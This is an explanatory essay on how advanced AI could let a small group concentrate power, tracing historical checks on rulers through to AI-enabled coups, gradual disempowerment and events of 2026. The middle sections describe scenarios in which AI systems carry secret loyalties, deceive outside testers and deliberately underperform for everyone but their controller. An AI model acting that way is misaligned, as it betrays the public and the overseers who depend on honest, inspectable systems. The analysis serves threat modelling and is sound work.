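# Concentration of power as a risk from advanced AI

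## What has kept rulers from holding all power?

Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate. Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do these people's work would remove that need. A very small group could then hold power without effective checks, even if the AI did exactly what its owners told it to do.

Extreme power concentration means that a very small group makes the decisions that matter for everyone else, with no effective check. Stead and Hobbs define it more narrowly in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. AI must enable an actor to acquire power, the actor must use that power to disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A strongman whom voters or generals could still remove would therefore not qualify.

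Ordinary inequality, however severe, does not meet this definition. In *Extreme power concentration* (2025), an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing careers, Rose Hadshar notes that over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. Yet no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1 per cent, so even the strongest actors have to take others into account. The definition also excludes AI systems taking power for themselves. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes this from a group of humans using AI to seize power over everyone else. Hadshar grants that the line is blurry, since many scenarios would involve some of both.

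### Divided institutions

One old safeguard against tyranny is to split power between offices. In Book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu argued that everyone who has power tends to abuse it and push it as far as it will go, so "power should be a check to power". He distinguished between making laws, carrying out public decisions and judging cases. A ruler who both makes and executes the laws can write tyrannical ones and enforce them tyrannically, and a judge who is also the legislator has arbitrary control over people's lives and liberty. Montesquieu also saw that separate offices might not be enough to divide power. Venice had a different body for each function, but the same nobility filled all three, and the result was close to a single power.

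In *Federalist No. 47* (1788), Madison called the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", even if those who held it were elected. He was defending the proposed United States constitution against critics who complained that it mixed the branches. He replied that Britain, which Montesquieu had used as his model, mixed them too, and that the danger arose only when whoever held all of one power also held all of another.

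Written limits on power still need people to enforce them, however. *The Federalist 51* explains how to give officials a reason to do so. Hamilton also claimed to have written it, but internal evidence points to Madison. It argues that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", which requires giving each official the legal means to resist the others and a personal reason to use them. Madison added a second division of power, between the national government and the states, and argued that a large republic contains so many interests that an oppressive majority would seldom form. He still considered dependence on the people the primary control on government and called the rest "auxiliary precautions".

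A determined leader can remove the checks on their power without abolishing the institutions that provide them. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, the researcher Tom Davidson describes how heads of state fill courts and legislatures with loyalists until no checks remain, which scholars call an executive coup. His main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. The process took years of struggle, and at every stage the leader needed people willing to serve in those institutions.

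### Rule by cooperation

The other classic answer rests on that need. In the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1550, the French magistrate Étienne de La Boétie asked why a million people obey one man, often a feeble one. A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he depends on his subjects to spy and strike for him. La Boétie thought that nobody had to attack such a ruler, because if people stopped supporting him he would "fall of his own weight and break in pieces", like a statue without its pedestal.

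La Boétie also explained why this seldom happens. Five or six confidants share the tyrant's plunder, six hundred people profit under them, and six thousand officials owe their posts to the six hundred, and so on down, until millions have some small stake in the regime. These people keep the ruler in power, but they are also a danger to him. La Boétie wrote that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by them.

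Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that force is always on the side of the governed, so governors have only opinion to support them. By opinion he meant people's belief that the government serves their interest and has a right to rule, along with their belief in a right to property. He thought this was true even of military despotism. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power, "like men, by their opinion". Hume reasoned that no ruler could govern by fear alone, because one man's physical strength can threaten only a few people. To terrify a nation, he needs helpers who obey him for some other reason.

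La Boétie and Hume don't explain when those helpers will desert. A million people may be able to bring down a tyrant, but the first hundred to try will probably go to prison. Selectorate theory is an attempt to work out each supporter's calculation. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) describes every political system by the size of two groups. The winning coalition is the people whose support a leader must keep to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone from whom a leader could draw such a coalition. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate was 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, all adults could vote, so the selectorate was huge, but the winning coalition was little more than the Republican Guard and Hussein's own clan.

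In a simple example, two countries each have a yearly revenue of 100 million and a selectorate of one million. The leader of the first needs 1,000 supporters and can pay them 100,000 each. The leader of the second needs 500,000 supporters and can pay them only 200 each. Either leader could instead spend the 100 million on courts, roads and clinics worth 1,000 to every inhabitant. Supporters in the second country would prefer these public goods to 200 in cash, so their leader does better to provide them, even without being kinder than the first leader. Supporters in the first country would each be 99,000 worse off with the public goods, and would look for a rival who promised to keep paying them.

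The same sizes determine how risky it is to desert. Imagine a rival who offers the same payments but will pick the new coalition at random from the selectorate. A defector's chance of a place in it is 1 in 1,000 in the first country and 1 in 2 in the second. Write R for revenue, W for the size of the winning coalition and S for the size of the selectorate. A loyal supporter receives R/W. A defector receives R/W with probability W/S, which averages out at R/S, or 100 in both countries. The expected cost of defecting is therefore

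R/W − R/S

which comes to 99,900 a year in the first country and 100 in the second. Insiders in the small coalition have good reason to stand by even a disastrous ruler, because so many others could take their place. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this a norm of loyalty, and it is weak in democracies, where leaders lose office more often. In practice a rival can also offer a large sum at once. The difficulty, as Bueno de Mesquita explained in Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), an event about *The Dictator's Handbook*, the popular account of the theory by Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, is that the rival cannot credibly promise to keep paying.

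Bueno de Mesquita and Smith have tested these predictions statistically, controlling for differences between countries and between years. Larger coalitions were associated with more public goods and less corruption. Coalition size had no significant effect on the average rate of economic growth, but it did affect how widely growth varied. Gallagher and Hanson, in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, doubt that the theory's two concepts are much use in autocracies where formal rules for succession are missing or irrelevant. They also criticize how the theory's proponents measure the two groups, since a dictator's essential supporters can't be counted like votes. The theory is more convincing about the direction of leaders' incentives than about any particular regime, but the argument about AI depends on the direction. Leaders gain by relying on a smaller coalition, and although none has yet ruled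 without one, AI replacements for supporters might make that possible.

### Coups and coup-proofing

Soldiers can remove a ruler faster than the ruler's other supporters can. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a military coup is mainly a problem of coordination. As Davidson summarised the reasoning on AXRP, few soldiers want to fire on their comrades and all of them want to be on the winning side, so each acts on a guess about what the others will do. A shared expectation is therefore self-fulfilling. An army may detest the government and still defend it because every soldier expects the rest to do so, but the same soldiers will obey the plotters if they come to expect the plotters to win.

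The plotters need to move the army from one expectation to the other, which is why they so often head for the radio station. A broadcast reaches every barracks at once, and each listener knows that the others have heard it. The announcement has to be believable, so it claims the backing of senior generals rather than the support of the whole nation. Troops outside the main public buildings make it look true, and a lack of objections makes it more convincing. Another method is to call the commanders together and tell them that everyone present has already agreed.

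A minority can win this way if the majority cannot find out that it is a majority. Hadshar cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. A group this small succeeds only when thousands of others stand aside, and those thousands could have acted differently. In mature democracies, soldiers expect one another to follow the constitution, and coups almost never occur. Controlling the army is not always enough, either. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which discontent was so widespread that the officers handed power back to a more democratic government.

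Rulers organize their forces to prevent coups, a practice political scientists call coup-proofing. James Quinlivan described the usual methods in a 1999 article on Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia. The ruler gives sensitive commands to relatives and members of a trusted sect or tribe, builds a second armed force beside the regular army, and has several security agencies watch the army and one another. The rivalry between these forces protects the ruler, whereas Madison wanted rivalry between the branches of government to limit rulers' power.

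Rulers who fear their soldiers can partly protect themselves by dividing or weakening the army, but they still need soldiers. Erica De Bruin found in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) that coup attempts fail more often where rulers have set up other forces to counterbalance the army, but that creating a new force can itself provoke officers into a coup before they lose their position. Caitlin Talmadge showed in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that armies fight badly when rulers promote officers for loyalty, restrict training and keep units from communicating.

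### Mass refusal and the narrow corridor

"Why Civil Resistance Works", a 2008 journal article by Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, comes close to testing La Boétie's idea that subjects could simply stop cooperating. It compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. A campaign counted as a success only if it reached its stated goal and had a discernible part in the outcome. Mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and mainly violent ones 26 per cent.

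Part of their explanation is that more people will join a strike or a boycott than a guerrilla band, and a large and varied crowd is likely to include relatives and neighbours of the police. Campaigns were much more likely to win when members of the security forces defected. In the Philippines in 1986, hundreds of thousands of civilians surrounded the camps where mutinous officers had taken refuge, and the troops President Ferdinand Marcos sent against them would not attack. Marcos fled within days. In Burma two years later, the crowds were also enormous, but the army stayed loyal and shot the protesters, and the military kept power.

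These figures do not prove that nonviolence causes success. Organisers may choose peaceful methods where the regime is already weak, and a movement that the police crush in its first week never grows large enough to enter the data. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth's 2020 article "The Future of Nonviolent Resistance" reported that their success rate reached 65 per cent in the 1990s but had been below 34 per cent since 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at 8 per cent. Chenoweth pointed to smaller crowds (average peak participation fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent), to movements that relied too much on street marches and too little on strikes, and to governments that had learned to divide and outlast their opponents. Refusing to cooperate was therefore already becoming a less reliable check on rulers before AI could replace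 any of the people who refuse.

Refusal can also bring down a ruler without producing a government that anyone can hold to account. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson compare the power of the state with the power of society, meaning people's ability to organise and make demands. Where the state is much stronger than society, the result is despotism, and their leading example is China. Where society is strong and the state is weak or absent, nobody can enforce rights or settle feuds, and custom and local strongmen keep people subordinate. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty lasts only in a narrow corridor between these extremes, where each side is strong enough to restrain the other.

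A country stays in the corridor only if its state and society both keep growing stronger. A state that gains the capacity to tax, police and provide services becomes more useful and more dangerous, so citizens have to become better organised to control it, and their demands push the state to do more. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who must run to stay in the same place. In ancient Athens, for instance, reformers built up public institutions while giving citizens new ways to restrain the powerful, such as ostracism, a vote to exile an overly powerful politician for ten years. On this account, a country can leave the corridor without anyone repealing a law, if the state's capacities grow much faster than society's ability to resist. The evidence is mostly historical cases. Acemoglu and Robinson have no agreed measure of either kind of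 strength, so it is hard to say in advance how close a country is to leaving the corridor.

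## How could AI let a ruler do without human supporters?

Researchers describe two ways AI could free rulers from needing people, one fast and one slow. In the fast version, a small group uses AI to seize a state. In the slow version, AI gradually takes over the work that gave ordinary people their bargaining power, without anyone having to plot it.

### Coups without soldiers

Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden argue for the fast version in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on advanced AI to do what earlier plotters needed people to do.

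The argument assumes AI much stronger than anything that existed when Forethought's report came out in April 2025. The report considers systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does, a leading company could run between one and ten billion copies by 2030, each working about five times as many hours as a person, which is equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers. The argument would hold even if these figures were far too high, since a coup needs thousands of loyal soldiers at most. It depends much more on the assumptions about skill and robots.

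Three things would then make a coup easier. One is singular loyalty, which means that an AI workforce's makers openly build it to obey one person or a small group. Forethought does not expect this by default, because there would be strong pressure for military and government systems to follow the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can ask for obedient machines without planning any crime. For example, an army might buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power and train them to obey both the law and the head of state. If nobody decides which takes priority, the robots may carry out illegal orders.

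A rule that makes military robots refuse unlawful orders is hard to write, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what the law is, and the robot would have to decide who is right. Generals may not want weapons that make such decisions, but human soldiers have limited rulers' power by making them. This matters even if an army is only partly automated, since small forces have carried out coups before.

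An AI system has a secret loyalty if it is secretly disposed to serve someone other than the person or institution it is supposed to work for. Forethought compares such a system to a human spy, except that an entire workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. The leaders of AI companies would have the best opportunity to create such systems. Researchers have already trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception is basic and easy to discover, and this training takes so much work that colleagues would probably notice. The danger would grow once AI did most AI research, because few humans would be watching and each generation of systems would help to build the next. Detection methods may improve too. Much depends on whether outside auditors have AI as capable as the company's own, and on how much of the company's work they can inspect.

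The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems, because rivals with equally good AI could still keep one another in check. Forethought expects access to narrow. Rising costs would leave fewer companies able to compete, a company whose AI sped up its own research might get far ahead of the others, and a government might merge the leading projects for security. Inside each project, managers would restrict the most dangerous capabilities and replace researchers with AI, until perhaps only a few executives or officials could use the best systems. A coup would still be possible with several equally capable companies, but a single dominant project would make it significantly more likely.

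A fictional scenario called Project Prometheus shows how these factors could strengthen one another. In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development into a single project under Dr Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, leaving no employees who could object to what he does next. Reeves also has sole use of an AI adviser, which recommends making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Outside testers miss the hidden loyalty because the project's AI is so far ahead of theirs, and the army deploys drones, tanks and communications networks with that loyalty built in. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

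The hidden loyalty could in turn protect Reeves's lead, if his systems deliberately performed worse for everyone but him. The story is only an illustration, and its weak point is that the army, the government and the security testers must all accept one supplier whose systems none of them can check. A second, independent supplier with comparable AI might expose the plot or at least leave Reeves without control of the whole force.

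AI could also help with a conventional coup. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most military personnel rely on the same AI system for advice. A handful of senior officers hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has effectively succeeded. Earlier plotters used radio broadcasts for the same purpose. This version needs much less automation because human soldiers still carry the weapons.

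### How far military automation has come

Armies were still far from replacing their soldiers in December 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites activists at a UN conference in Geneva who said that armies have used armed drones able to strike targets independently in a few conflicts, but not widely. Governments at the conference agreed on 21 November to spend two more years working on a possible accord about such weapons, but did not commit to binding rules. The conference worked by consensus, so one country could block any agreement, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, as Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

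The United States plans to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September in response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting. The Pentagon wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary could delegate existing authorities if Congress did not act.

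Hegseth's plan includes new military career paths for people who specialise in autonomous systems, so it would not create an army without soldiers. But it supports Forethought's prediction that competition between armies will drive automation. A single headquarters for robotic forces also makes it more important to decide whose orders the robots obey.

### Losing power without a coup

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence these systems explicitly, when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need them. A state that ruins its workers and soldiers, for example, also ruins itself. The implicit influence may matter more, but it is easy to overlook because every society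 so far has had it.

Countries that live on oil offer a partial preview. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the harm that resource wealth can do to their politics is part of the "resource curse". A government that gets its income from oil has less need to tax its citizens, who then have less reason to take part in politics. It can also use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001) and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, after following individual countries over much longer periods. They found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Some oil states may therefore have been autocratic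 for reasons unrelated to oil.

The "intelligence curse" is the same argument with AI in place of oil. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour receives about 60 per cent of US output. If a government taxed wages and profits at the same rate, a policy that raised all wages by a tenth, such as better schooling, would increase its revenue by 6 per cent, assuming profits stayed the same. If AI did most of the work and labour's share fell to 5 per cent, the same policy would add only 0.5 per cent, so a government seeking revenue would do better to build data centres than schools.

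AI could weaken citizens further than oil has. Even the richest oil monarchy depends on the police and officials it pays with oil money, and they might desert it. AI could provide the money and also do many of their jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push every institution in this direction. A company that kept humans in charge of its decisions would lose business to faster rivals, and a state that did so might fall behind other states. Culture would also change. Ideas that badly harmed the communities that held them have usually died out with those communities, but AI systems could create and spread ideas without depending on human communities.

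These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation could spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which would help them automate more. An attempt to protect people in one area might also weaken them in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Nobody goes hungry, but people now depend for their economic security on a government that no longer depends on them for money, so it has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden.

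David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, extended the argument to civil liberties in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. Duvenaud thinks that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Wiblin pointed out that unemployed citizens would have more time than ever to protest, and AI to help them. Duvenaud replied that this was why governments would crack down. A state can tolerate road blocks when most people have to be at work, but perhaps not when 30 or 40 per cent of the population is free to join in every day. Governments have also had to let people move about freely so they could do their jobs, and that reason for tolerance would disappear too.

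### Surveillance

Crackdowns have always required many informers and police. AI can watch far more people than human agents can, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest that an advanced state might predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government. Forethought adds that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could investigate every opponent for minor offences and ignore the same offences among supporters.

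The best-known quantitative evidence comes from China. In "AI-tocracy" (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after experiencing unrest. To test whether it worked, the economists used the fact that people protest more in good weather. Good weather led to less unrest in places that had already invested more in the technology than in places that had invested less, which suggests that the technology suppressed protest. This supports the claim that AI makes policing more effective. But the study covers local unrest under a government that already had a large police force, so it doesn't show whether a ruler could do without the police.

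### Would rulers really stop needing people?

Norway is a counterexample to the resource curse. It was a democracy long before oil was discovered in the North Sea in 1969, and it has remained one. The state saves much of its oil income in a fund and follows a rule that limits how much the government spends each year. Strong institutions can evidently survive sudden wealth, at least if they exist before the wealth arrives. But Norway kept taxing wages and purchases, and Norwegians kept running its ministries, courts and army. AI would bring a huge new source of income and also replace workers and officials, and no country has yet had to cope with both.

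Another objection is that a ruler would exchange one set of supporters for another, because people would still have to maintain the AI and make its chips. A few engineers might be more dangerous to a ruler than thousands of ordinary officials if the ruler could not threaten to replace them. Forethought replies that AI could automate the engineers' work too, and that a ruler could eventually replace even close allies. Chip suppliers are harder to replace, because advanced chips come from a long chain of specialised companies in several countries. These companies could refuse to sell a new ruler more chips, but the chips already in the ruler's data centres would normally keep working. Dependence on suppliers might therefore limit how long a regime lasted or how fast it grew, but it would do little to stop a quick coup.

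Davidson objects to the slow version in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper. Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence once their labour has no value, but doubts that everyone would. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. The leaders of a few countries and companies could also ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading and agree to change course. Davidson guesses that extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers and users did not intend) is about ten times as likely as all humans losing power even though developers have solved the technical problem of making AI do what they intend.

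Kulveit replied in the comments that formal power can become empty. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much they collect or how the government spends it. Kulveit thinks the people at the top of states and large companies often serve the institution more than they control it, and that AI systems built to serve the institution could leave them with little to do but approve its decisions. Another commenter objected that the English kings' loss of power looks more like a violent takeover than gradual disempowerment, because Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and their successors overthrew James II.

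This disagreement matters less for extreme power concentration than it seems to, because Davidson and Kulveit both think ordinary people could lose their influence without a coup. They differ mainly over whether the elite would lose theirs too. Davidson calls the slow process a distinct route to concentrated power, because owners and officials could end up in control just by letting competition continue.

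Davidson also argues that people would have time to respond to a gradual process, whereas a coup might be over before anyone could resist. Petr Jedlička goes further in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objecting that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In the past, people have organised against technologies and changed how societies used them, and the expectation of powerful AI could provoke serious conflict before it arrived. This is a good reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth, but it is less clear that resistance would succeed. Strikes and protests get much of their force from workers and soldiers, whom AI might by then have replaced, so people would have to act while those methods still worked.

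The slow process could also make a coup easier. Forethought lists a government's loss of dependence on its taxpayers as one of the changes that would do so, since citizens would be less able to resist. If people had already lost the means to object, a leader might never need to use robots to suppress them.

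## Who could end up in control, and could it last?

If AI lets a small group take over one country without human supporters, that group might then dominate the rest of the world. In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), an article for Forethought's newsletter, Stefan Torges estimates a roughly 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. A group counts as in control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it.

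The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans at almost all tasks, arrives this century. It also assumes that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Doubt about either assumption lowers the estimate. A reader who gave superintelligence a 70 per cent chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 70 per cent chance of being solved if it did, would lower the estimate to about 11 per cent.

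Torges gave each route to power a range of probabilities and added up the midpoints to get 23 per cent. The ranges combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, so the total is one researcher's judgement. Torges puts the chance of some country gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals, at about 70 per cent. Nearly every route depends on this, so halving that figure would cut the total almost in half. The estimate leaves out gradual disempowerment because Torges counts only cases in which someone deliberately seizes power.

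### Autocrats, presidents and companies

Most of the 23 per cent involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its leader already controls the army, faces few checks and could take charge of the country's AI developers fairly easily, so the main remaining obstacle is getting ahead in AI. Torges lists ways to do this, including stealing the trained models of foreign companies, sabotaging their work, investing on a massive scale and putting AI into military use faster. Democracies could respond with export controls, better security and investment of their own. Torges gives this route 2 to 10 per cent. It is more plausible if superintelligence takes a long time to arrive, because an autocracy's higher savings and lighter regulation would have longer to make a difference.

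The other major route is an alliance between an elected head of government and a leading AI company. A president has legal authority and commands the armed forces, but needs officials and soldiers to carry out orders and usually has to leave office after a fixed term. The company may have AI that could replace those people, but it has no army and no right to govern. An alliance could create any of the conditions that make a coup easier, such as AI loyal to one leader or exclusive access to the best systems. It would also remove the government as an obstacle, the most obvious one a company acting alone would face.

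Routes involving only company leaders add up to about 8 per cent because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. It can send police to the company's offices, cut off its data centres or take over the company. The company would have to hide its plans or become strong enough to resist before officials acted.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, is more worried about companies. Cotra's *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) starts from the idea that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Only AI may be able to find software flaws and detect fraud fast enough to keep up with other AI. This defense works as long as the defenders' AI is about as good as the attackers'.

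The leading AI companies have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. But if AI greatly accelerated AI research, the same few months would mean a much larger difference in ability. If progress became ten times as fast, a company three months ahead would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and its rivals' systems might be useless against its own. The police and the army would have to rely on that company's AI, even for protection against the company. If the AI secretly obeyed the chief executive, it would be as if double agents ran the whole government. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

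Cotra and Torges disagree more about whether the government would notice and act in time than about what a company could do. One reader replied to Cotra that the government was more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, which would reduce the danger from companies but increase the danger from heads of government. A government might also not want to intervene. In a scenario that Hadshar discussed in an interview with 80,000 Hours, one company's executives come to dominate the United States, and eventually the world, without needing to fight the army. Candidates win elections by offering the best material benefits, and voters accept this because they are getting rich, while a small group decides foreign policy and shapes what people believe.

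Recent US policy does not suggest that the government is watching companies closely. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House, and President Trump signed it too. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and makes no public authority responsible for receiving reports or imposing penalties. Officials still have the power to stop a company, but they may not learn in time that they need to.

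Cotra suggests two remedies. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, so none could keep the best AI to itself, and they would have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. An outside party would need to verify both. Trying to keep several companies equally capable would be harder, and a closer race would leave each of them less time to make its systems safe.

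### Are the leaders pulling away?

The cost of competing at the frontier is rising. Anthropic raised nearly $94 billion when it sold shares on the stock market in November, according to Critical Takes' *Newsletter No 27* (2026). Fortune reported in "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree" that Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026. Few newcomers could raise such sums. Smaller companies can use open models, which anyone may download and run, but large-scale use still depends on a few suppliers of chips and data centres, according to a map of power concentration risks on LessWrong.

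Several companies could still compete even if costs stay high. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible markets, depending on whether entry stays expensive and whether models become interchangeable. If entry is expensive but models are interchangeable, AI resembles crude oil, which a handful of giant companies sell at similar prices. If each new generation needs more capital and stays distinctive, the largest technology companies keep the market to themselves. If costs fall sharply, many companies catch up and AI resembles generic medicine. Gahntz considers the outcome unsettled. None of these markets would by itself give anyone control of a state, but the number of suppliers affects whether a government or an army could switch to another one.

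The companies with the best public models remain close together. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of overall ability and trailed it by three points on another. These comparisons cover only released models, so a company that kept its strongest system for its own research could be further ahead than they show.

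There is better evidence that progress is speeding up, at least at one company. In "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026", METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. At that speed, a three-month lead equals six months of progress at the earlier rate, which is far smaller than the runaway lead Cotra fears. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that evidence could help other developers speed up.

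Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI was not yet building itself. According to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and an internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed an unusually strong model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, senior executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases".

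The two companies may be measuring different things. But if both reports are right, and AI is accelerating research at Anthropic and not at Google, the gap between them should widen. By December it had not clearly done so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes the acceleration is industry-wide. In an essay quoted in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer and that companies should slow down. Even if every company sped up equally, a lead of a few months would become a larger difference in ability, unless the companies behind could catch up by copying the leader.

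Antitrust law, the usual remedy for dominant companies, offers only partial protection against concentration of power through AI. US authorities can block mergers and sue companies that exclude rivals unfairly. But the law doesn't forbid a company to become dominant by making a better product, which is how an AI developer would most likely pull ahead. Cases also take years. The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020, and the court did not order remedies until September 2025. If an AI developer's lead grew within months, a case like that would finish too late to prevent it. Antitrust law also doesn't stop a president from using the government's own powers to gain control of AI.

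Antitrust law may also make it harder for companies to agree to slow down. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. In September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown"). In the US Chamber of Commerce's "AI & Antitrust" (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Their caution makes sense, since companies allowed to coordinate on safety might also coordinate against newcomers.

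### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government and the AI company Anthropic have already fought over who sets the limits on an AI system. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which allows it to exclude the company from defence work. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case".

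In August, however, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation of Anthropic, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld", an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for power concentration. The dispute supports Torges's view that a government can punish even a leading AI company, and that companies acting alone face a serious obstacle. The appeals court's majority also accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That concern is a mild version of Cotra's worry about double agents, and it is reasonable for any army that depends on software it can't inspect.

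The restrictions Anthropic wanted would have limited two of the main ways a ruler could use AI against the public. If the government can force a supplier to drop such limits, or switch to one that never asks for them, a future president will have one less obstacle to using AI in those ways. But letting the company impose whatever limits it likes would mean that unelected executives decide what an army may do. So far neither side has been able to decide the matter alone, because both have had to argue their case in court. That check works only if the government obeys court rulings, and AI could replace some of the people who would have to enforce them.

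### Could anyone hold power for ever?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent internal and external threats to its supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world government as well as a tyranny. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a project with a decisive strategic advantage could use it to form a singleton, though it might choose not to. The United States did not try to conquer the world while it was the only country with nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949.

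Bostrom's idea leaves open how long a singleton run by a few people would last. Lock-in, in the broad sense, means that a state of affairs, such as a regime, has become so stable that it could last indefinitely. *What is lock-in*, a post comparing definitions of the term, describes the physicist Jess Riedel's view that if a singleton run by AI has values that do not change over time, those values are locked in.

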